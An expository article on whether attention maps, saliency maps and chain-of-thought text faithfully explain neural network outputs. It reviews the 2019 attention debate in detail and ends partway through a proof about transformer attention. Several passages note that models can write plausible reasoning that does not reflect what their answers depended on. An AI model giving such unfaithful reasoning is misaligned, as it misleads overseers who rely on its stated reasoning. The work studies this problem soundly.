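# Attention maps, saliency maps and stated reasoning: by-products of neural networks that were mistaken for explanations

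## What it means for a by-product to explain a model

People read attention maps, saliency maps and stated reasoning to find out why a neural network gave a particular output. An attention map shows the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image, brightest where a small change in the pixels would change the output most. Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before or with its answer. All three draw on something networks already produced for another purpose. Researchers later tested whether they correctly show what the output depends on, and the results were often poor.

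A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear step. It repeats this over many layers until it produces an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The weights are set during training. An algorithm compares the output with the correct answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples.

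That procedure doesn't require any single weight to stand for something a person could name. Even much simpler models can mislead a reader who takes their weights for reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, so a reader can learn far less from looking at it.

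People ask for explanations of single outputs, usually in terms of the input. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), describes these as helping a practitioner say why the model made a particular prediction. Accuracy figures can't show this. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have given them lower priority. An explanation showing that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would have exposed the problem, if it was correct about the model.

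### Faithful and plausible explanations

That proviso separates plausibility from faithfulness. Lipton had already warned that a system trained to imitate human commentary might produce explanations that fail to describe a program's decisions, "however plausible they appear". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines both properties. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no agreed account of a model's "reasoning process", so a narrower wording is easier to work with: a faithful explanation correctly reports what the output depended on.

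Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan based almost entirely on the applicant's postcode, and a separate piece of software writes a refusal letter that gives low income as the reason. The applicant's income is modest, so any loan officer would find the letter plausible, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't report what the model's score was based on. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and gets the same refusal. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood reads a thousand such letters and finds no sign of it. A letter that gave the postcode as the reason would have been faithful, but the same loan officer might well have thought it was a mistake.

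Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a real application, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They think a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

Showing the bank's letters to more loan officers would not establish whether the letters are faithful to the model, because the officers' approval measures only plausibility. Anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would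 make better decisions, but the highlighting would still misrepresent which words the model had used.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it doesn't match the model. In practice, it matters more how far an explanation can be relied on, for which model and on which inputs. This standard fairly protects the methods that follow from being rejected over one counterexample, but their defenders still have to measure how reliable they are.

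### Removing an input to see what changes

Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the output. A "feature" here can be a pixel, a word or an entry on a form. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Attribution can provide either kind, but attention maps and saliency maps are at issue here as local explanations.

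The simplest way to find such a score is to take the feature away and run the model again. If f(x) is the output for the full input x, and x∖i is the same input without feature i, then the score of that feature is

f(x) − f(x∖i).

Suppose the loan model gives the applicant a 0.35 chance of repaying and the bank requires 0.50. Blanking out the postcode raises the figure to 0.70, while blanking out the income raises it only to 0.37. The scores are −0.35 for postcode and −0.02 for income, which refutes the refusal letter. Blanking out part of the input is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one part of the input, the model or its reasoning to see whether the output changes. Covert and colleagues found the same principle of removal in 26 published methods. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one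 circumstance.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture stayed visible. They also drew pictures of the patterns that activated particular groups of units inside the network. For a photograph of a car, the group with the strongest response had picked out the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. The drawing accurately showed what those units responded to, but only the intervention could show that it was wrong to take this as the reason for the label "car".

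Removal has its own weaknesses. The tester must choose what replaces a missing feature, and Covert and colleagues list several options, including a neutral value, an average over many possible values, and a separate model trained without the feature. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that if the training data had no such gaps, the model's output for the altered input is extrapolation and may reveal little about the feature's normal role. This applies to the loan model, because no application in the bank's records had a blank postcode. Redundant features are another problem. If the form also asks for the district's name, blanking the postcode alone may change nothing, because the district carries the same information. Interventions therefore produce evidence that needs interpreting, but unlike a convincing picture, that evidence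 concerns what happens to the output.

### What the three by-products were for

From here on, "by-product" means something that a model computes or writes for another purpose, such as accuracy or training, and that people then read as an explanation. By-products are one kind of windfall, which is an unplanned finding or side effect of other work that appears to make AI systems safer or easier to understand.

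Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier neural systems squeezed a whole source sentence into a single list of numbers, a vector, and produced the translation from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source position. Before each new word of the translation, their network gives every position a score, converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum of the vectors:

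c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ.

Here the h's are the vectors, the α's are the attention weights, and c is what the network uses to choose the next word. The change was meant to improve translation, and for English-to-French models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The weights can also be plotted as a grid, with source words along one side and translated words along the other. Bahdanau and colleagues used this grid to read which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. For "European Economic Area", the grid followed the reversed word order of the French.

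Gradients were used to train neural networks before anyone plotted them. Training needs the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by working backwards through the network from the output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the same procedure to a trained network, holding the weights fixed and taking the derivative of a class score with respect to the image. This gives a number for each colour channel of each pixel, whose size is the rate at which the score responds to a small change there. A saliency map plots the largest size at each pixel. Making one requires a single backward pass and no labels beyond those already used in training.

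They interpreted the result as importance by analogy with linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the derivative gives that function's weights. The interpretation therefore holds only for small changes to that image. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

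Written reasoning improves models' test scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each with its intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out its own steps. This more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They listed as another benefit that the text offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", and added in brackets that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

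Developers later moved from prompting for such text to training with it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but not for what the reasoning said. Over training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew longer. The text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language, accepting a slight loss of performance in exchange for text that people preferred. This reward made the reasoning more legible, which bears on its plausibility, but did not check whether the text matched what the answer depended on.

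### The argument in three premises

The same argument supports the use of all three as explanations, though people seldom write it out:

1. Availability: the model already produces X.
2. Appearance: X looks like a reason for the output.
3. Dependence: the output depends on X in the way X suggests.
4. Conclusion: therefore X explains the output.

Anyone can confirm availability and appearance by running the model and looking at the result, but dependence is a claim about cause and effect, which looking can't settle. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, assumes dependence when it predicts that chain-of-thought explanations will be "adequately faithful since their outputs reflect the model's inherent reasoning". The survey later reports that models often write plausible reasoning in support of wrong answers, and that the text may not be faithful. Chaszczewicz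 (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, found a similar order of events in the histories of saliency and attention. A method with appealing output came first, and later tests of its reliability disagreed with one another.

The kind of dependence an explanation requires differs from case to case. Attention weights enter the computation, so the output depends on them in a trivial sense. Reading an attention map as an explanation assumes something stronger, that the words with large weights mattered most. A saliency map plays no part in producing the output. It is a faithful explanation only if the output depends on the pixels it highlights, even when they change by more than the tiny amounts a derivative describes.

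There is some early evidence that written reasoning explains a model's answers. Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, or write the steps after the answer. Neither variant did much better than having no steps, so the gain from written reasoning seems to depend on real steps that come before the answer. They also read 50 of one model's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in 48. But the first result is about average scores, and a model could write sound mathematics and still reach its answer in some other way. Neither check can detect an influence that the text leaves out.

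Madsen and colleagues argue that standard training rewards prediction and does not directly encourage informative gradients or written reasoning that matches a model's internal computation. They work at Guide Labs, whose paper presents the company's own model as the remedy. Their argument shows that standard training does not guarantee a faithful by-product, but it might still produce one. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the more useful conclusion that calling a model "inherently interpretable", as researchers had called models with attention, is a claim to verify with the same tests as any other explanation. Researchers tested attention by swapping in different weights and watching the output. They tested saliency maps by randomizing the network, and stated reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that followed the hint said so.

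## Attention weights in recurrent models and the experiments of 2019

The debate over attention as an explanation began with tests on text classifiers, which assign a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, with an attention layer just before the output. That layer worked in nearly the same way as the one Bahdanau and colleagues had designed for translation, now called additive attention.

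### How additive attention produces an output

At each word, a recurrent network combines a vector for that word with the vector from the previous step to produce a new vector, called a hidden state. Many of the 2019 experiments used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that can carry information over long stretches of text. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, processes the text once from each end and joins the two hidden states at each word. A text of n words then has hidden states h₁ to hₙ, which the network turns into a prediction in four steps.

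1. It gives each hidden state a score, eᵢ = a · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q). The query q is a vector for what the model needs to find, such as the question in a question-answering task. A plain classifier has no question, so learned numbers take its place. Training also sets a, W₁ and W₂, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The sum inside the brackets gives additive attention its name.
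2. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)). Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. It forms the weighted sum of the hidden states, c, as in the translation network.
4. It multiplies c by another set of trained numbers, θ, and converts the result into a probability.

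Multiplying θ by the weighted sum gives the same result as multiplying it by each hidden state first and then taking the weighted sum. Each position therefore makes a contribution vᵢ = θ · hᵢ, and the score before the conversion to a probability is

s = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

Suppose a text has three words whose contributions are 2, 2 and −1. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 1.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it is 0.4 + 1.4 − 0.1, which is also 1.7. A heatmap would highlight the first word in one case and the second word in the other, but the prediction is the same. Not every rearrangement preserves the score. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give −0.1, because most of the weight falls on the only word that counts against the label.

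### Claims that attention made models interpretable

Researchers soon offered the weights as a reason to trust such models, especially in medicine. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built an attention model for electronic health records and tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients. They reported accuracy comparable to that of recurrent networks and "ease of interpretability comparable to traditional models", such as logistic regression. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign diagnosis and treatment codes to clinicians' notes, using attention to select the relevant passages for each code. After a physician evaluated the results, they concluded that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". The physician's evaluation did not show whether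 the codes depended on the selected passages.

In translation, attention weights had already proved a poor guide to which words corresponded. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the weights with the output of a traditional program for matching words across two languages, and argued that attention did not play the same role as the word alignments in older statistical systems. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) gives an example in which the weights for "will" and "come" fall on words other than those an alignment pairs with them.

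In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) collected claims of interpretability and summarized the common view with a sentence they attributed to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The 2016 paper, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed studying networks differently, by erasing words or hidden units and measuring the effect on the network's decisions. Jain and Wallace acknowledged in a footnote that Wallace had himself once presented a form of attention as interpretable.

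### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights were faithful, they would agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights would produce different predictions.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace trained models on a range of tasks. Several were two-way classification tasks: judging sentiment in single sentences (the SST dataset) and full film reviews (IMDB), detecting adverse drug reactions in tweets, and telling hockey from baseball in newsgroup posts and business from world news in AG News. Two more used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. In one, the model decided whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The remaining tasks were question answering, on CNN news articles and a set of toy problems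 called bAbI, and SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, meaning the size of the derivative of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which is the removal score from the loan example, calculated for each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. This looks at every pair of words and counts how often two rankings put the pair in the same order:

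τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained models with an averaging encoder, which has no recurrence and passes each word through one layer on its own before attention combines the results. The table gives some of the average correlations they found. For tasks with two classes, the figures are for the class labelled 0.

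| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On IMDB, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put just under 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With the averaging encoder, they agree on a little over 80%. The BiLSTM's attention therefore correlates with the other measures, but too weakly for a reader to rely on the order of the highlighted words.

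Gradients are also a flawed measure of importance, and Jain and Wallace did not treat either gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. They argued that poor agreement with both should worry anyone who relied on attention. They also considered whether τ was low because most words in a review hardly matter and two good rankings could easily order those words differently. But that should equally have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on every task except SNLI. They could not rule out that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words, which is a serious gap because people notice those words on a heatmap.

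### Why a weight may not belong to its word

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder was why attention weights were a poor guide to each word's importance. Bahdanau and colleagues had written in 2014 that each hidden state "contains information about the whole input sequence", with a strong focus on the words near its position. They had also described an attention weight as the importance of a hidden state, which isn't the same as the importance of the word at that position.

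When a BiLSTM reads the sentence "The film was a waste of time", it carries information about "waste" forward into the hidden states for "of" and "time" and backward into those for "was" and "film". A large weight on the hidden state for "time" may therefore bring information about "waste" into the weighted sum. The heatmap will still highlight "time", because the program that draws it places each weight over the word at the same position.

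The derivatives show the difference between the two encoders. Let xᵢ be the vector for word i, and hold the attention weights fixed as Jain and Wallace did. In the averaging encoder, xᵢ affects only its own hidden state, so

∂s/∂xᵢ = αᵢ (θ · ∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ).

In a recurrent encoder, xᵢ affects all of them:

∂s/∂xᵢ = α₁ (θ · ∂h₁/∂xᵢ) + … + αₙ (θ · ∂hₙ/∂xᵢ).

With the averaging encoder, the attention weight multiplies the whole gradient, so the two will agree to some extent because of the arithmetic. The figure of 0.65 on IMDB is therefore weaker evidence for attention than it looks. With the recurrent encoder, a word can have a large gradient but a small attention weight, because it can affect the output through other positions.

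### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction by shuffling each text's weights among its positions while keeping the hidden states fixed. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance. For a model with two classes, this distance is the change in the probability of either class.

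For many texts with one very large attention weight, shuffling the weights barely changed the model's output. The model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its heatmap suggested that the word "waste" was largely responsible. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

They then searched for what they called adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single set of new weights α′, the problem is to

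maximise JSD(α′, α) while keeping TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε.

TVD is the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original one. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put no weight on the same positions. Jain and Wallace set ε at 0.01 for classification, so the new weights could change a probability by at most one percentage point. For question answering, which has many more possible answers, they allowed 0.05.

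In every dataset, Jain and Wallace found many texts whose attention weights could move close to the maximum distance while the prediction stayed within that limit. Texts with a single dominant weight were only slightly harder to alter. For the negative review, the search produced a heatmap that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output.

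The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights that preserved the output were easy to find. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction drops if attention moves away from them. A discharge summary without the diagnosis has no such words, so it matters little where the attention goes. Attention can therefore show what the output depends on when the evidence is concentrated in a few words, but a reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell whether it is.

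They acknowledged that they had studied a handful of attention mechanisms, mainly on recurrent networks, and had left out tasks such as translation, where the output is a sequence. They also admitted that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective, that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that one prediction might have several plausible explanations. Their critics built on these last two points.

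### Erasing the largest weight

Although a hidden state mixes information from several words, the attention weights may still correctly rank the hidden states by importance. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this more modest claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran only the final part of the network. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training.

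Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In the main design, one attention layer combined words into sentences and another combined sentences into a document. The tests changed only the second layer, which usually weighed ten or fewer sentences. For each document, Serrano and Smith erased the highest-weighted sentence and, separately, a random other sentence, and noted whether each erasure changed the predicted label.

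| Dataset | Only erasing the top weight changes the label | Only erasing a random weight does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

Erasing the highest attention weight changed the model's label more often than erasing a random one. On IMDB, the label changed in 14.4% of cases, against 3.6% for a random weight. But on every dataset, erasing the highest weight left the label unchanged in at least 85% of cases. Serrano and Smith suggested that this was partly due to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

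The weighted sum itself helps to explain these results. Erasing position i and rescaling the other weights lowers the score by

αᵢ (vᵢ − s) / (1 − αᵢ).

In the three-word example with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, erasing the first word lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.0, while erasing the second lowers it only to 1.625. The effect of erasing a position depends on both its weight and the gap between its contribution and the average s. If the encoder has spread the same evidence over the whole text, every contribution is close to s. Shuffling the weights then has little effect on the score, as does erasing a position, even one with a large weight.

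Because of the redundancy problem, Serrano and Smith also erased several hidden states together, going down the attention ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should require only a few erasures. They compared it with a random order, an order by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and an order by the product of gradient and weight. Attention often did better than the random order. In all 16 models with an encoder, however, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The product did slightly better than the gradient in many cases, which makes sense because the weight alone doesn't show what the hidden state contributes.

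A result in their appendix favours attention. In 14 of 24 models, erasing only the item ranked highest by attention changed the label more often than erasing only the item ranked highest by gradients. The advantage of gradients came from texts where the label changed only after several erasures.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" also compared encoders, and this comparison gives the best evidence for the mixing explanation. In recurrent models that applied attention directly to hundreds of words, the label often changed only after a very large share of the words had been erased. It changed much sooner when the encoder was a convolution, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours. With no encoder, the share that had to be erased fell sharply, and attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. The tests covered only classification and only the last attention layer.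 The paper concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

### The reply: attention is part of the model

Sarah Wiegreffe, a co-author of the 2018 paper on medical codes, and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They had first set out their objections in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response to the discussion that followed. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but they objected to the inference from alternative weights.

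One objection is that Jain and Wallace set those weights directly, separately for each text. In a trained network, the weights come from a scoring layer that learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace did not show that a single model, with one set of trained parameters, would produce such weights across a whole dataset. The average IMDB film review has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded.

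Despite the objection, shuffling the weights did show that many predictions hardly depended on where the attention went. But the objection weakens the further claim that the adversarial heatmap explains the prediction as well as the original one, because the network used the original weights and might never have produced the adversarial ones.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection was that people who offer attention as an explanation don't claim it is the only one. Jain and Wallace had assumed that if "waste" and "was" can each carry most of the weight for the same output, neither heatmap explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false or meaningless.

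The three-word example supports them on this point. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 1.7, as do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. But in the network that uses the first set, erasing the first hidden state changes the score by 0.7, while erasing the second changes it by 0.075. The first position matters more in that network, even though another set of weights gives the same score. An equivalent heatmap therefore can't by itself show that the original ranks the positions incorrectly.

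It does refute a different claim, that the model gave this output because it attended to the first word instead of the second. People who point to a highlighted word in a heatmap often mean something like this. But the output would have been the same if the attention on the two words had been swapped.

Wiegreffe and Pinter said the disagreement depended on the definition of explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it need not be unique, and people should judge its plausibility. Jain and Wallace had not asked anyone to do this. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to show how the model's inputs produce its outputs. Under that definition, attention analysis has not explained a model that can give the same prediction with very different attention weights. A person using an explanation to audit a model needs this stricter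 definition. Jain and Wallace had taken a middle position, allowing that a heatmap might show enough evidence to produce the output without showing all the evidence. They thought this acceptable in some settings, but preferred a model that highlights every plausible explanation.

### Tests that kept the model whole

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTMs on six of the classification tasks. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight, so that the network averaged its hidden states. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On AG News, uniform weights scored 0.960 against 0.964 for learned attention. On the diabetes task the gap was much larger, 0.706 against 0.775. They dropped AG News and the newsgroup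 posts from the later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling the weights on those datasets could not show whether attention explains the predictions of a model that relies on it.

Their next test measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary. They trained eight models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and compared the weights. On SST, the weights were similar across models. On diabetes summaries that the models labelled negative, the weights varied widely, so it meant less that Jain and Wallace could also change them greatly. But this variation also made the heatmaps for that class an unreliable guide to the signs of diabetes in general, because another training run would have produced different ones.

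They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They took a simple model, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each word passes through a layer without any information about its neighbours. They then trained this model with fixed attention weights from another source, which they called guides. These are the F1 scores that Wiegreffe and Pinter reported:

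| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple MLP performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is hard to explain if the LSTM's weights are arbitrary or have lost all connection with the words at their positions. The result is good evidence that the LSTM had learned which words carry information about the label, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. The weights can mark words that are useful to a second model even if the LSTM's prediction for a particular text depended on something else. On IMDB, the guided MLP scored 0.905 and the full LSTM 0.902, but similar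 scores don't show that the two models reached their answers in the same way.

The adversarial weights in the last row came from their fourth test, which met their own objection to searching text by text. They trained a complete new model, Mₐ, on the whole training set, to imitate the predictions of the base model, M_b, with attention as different as possible. For each text, the loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

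The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and subtracting it rewards attention that differs from the base model's. The number λ sets how much that reward counts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training an adversarial model on IMDB, with an F1 of 0.906, whose predictions differed from the base model's by 0.014 on average. Its attention weights were an average distance of 0.405 from the base model's, out of a maximum of 0.69. They reached similar distances on the other three datasets without losing accuracy. Increasing the distance further usually reduced performance. On the diabetes dataset, raising it from 0.409 to 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. SST was the exception, as attention could change almost without limit with little loss of performance.

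Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, though Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easy. That method searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text. In a review that contained the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", it put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarially trained model still spread noticeable weight over several.

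The adversarial weights were much worse guides than the LSTM's own on the diabetes, SST and IMDB datasets. They worked well for anaemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed to a few telling words in those texts and to an adversary that had stayed closer to the base model. The results on the other three datasets show that two models can make nearly the same predictions while only one has weights that pick out useful words. The adversary is also a different network with its own hidden states, so each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. The adversary's existence shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a particular heatmap, but it doesn't show which words the base model's output depended on.

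### What both sides accepted

Both sides accepted that attention in these recurrent models agreed only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out measures, and that very different weights could often accompany almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace had reported that attention behaved better with simple encoders and on texts with a few decisive words. They still disagreed about the default position, with Jain and Wallace advising against treating standard attention as an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wanting researchers to test each model and task. In their summary in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter cautioned against "a one-size-fits-all stance".

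After the exchange, researchers continued to describe attention in different ways. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) called the use of attention for interpretability "still an open discussion". Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, still described each weight as "a direct indication" of how important a feature vector is relative to the others.

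The 2019 experiments used small classifiers trained on English text, most with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention, in which a layer produces a new vector for every position, might behave differently. Current language models are built from many self-attention layers, and the problem of different weights producing the same output takes another form in these models.

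## Attention maps in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use self-attention layers instead of a recurrent encoder. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a vector. The self-attention layers then update all the vectors together. At each position, a layer multiplies the current vector by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j give a score, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. As in the recurrent models, softmax turns the scores into attention weights, αᵢⱼ, but the layer now uses them to weight and sum the values.

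The recurrent classifiers of 2019 mostly produced one list of attention weights per text. Self-attention produces a list for every position, so the map for a text with n positions is a grid with n rows and n columns. Each set of query, key and value matrices forms a head, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. The standard version of BERT, an early transformer language model, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 grids for every text. A single attention map shown for such a model is therefore either one selected grid or an average of several.

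After each attention step, the network adds the heads' outputs to the vector already at that position. An MLP then processes each position separately, and the network adds its output too. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Position 5 starts out as word 5, but each layer mixes in values from other positions, so a large weight on position 5 in a late layer falls on a blend of many words. Attention maps also leave out the residual stream and the MLPs, which both affect the output.

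Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. On 408 short examples, they used gradients to estimate each input token's share in every later vector. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions. Yet a simple linear transformation could still recover the position's own token from 93% of the last-layer vectors, so a vector can identify its token even when it depends mostly on others.

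### Many sets of weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that barely changed a prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a transformer processes a long text, there are always alternative weights that leave an attention head's output exactly the same.

Take one row of weights, a, for a text of 512 tokens. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the positions supply to the weighted sum, so that the head's output is aT. Now change the weights by some amount δ. The output stays the same if δT = 0. Because each value has only 64 numbers, the rows of T span at most 64 dimensions, and this condition amounts to at most 64 independent equations. The weights must still add up to 1, which adds one more equation: the entries of δ must add up to 0. With 512 unknowns and at most 65 equations, there are at least

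512 − 64 − 1 = 447

independent directions in which the weights can change. They must also stay positive, but softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

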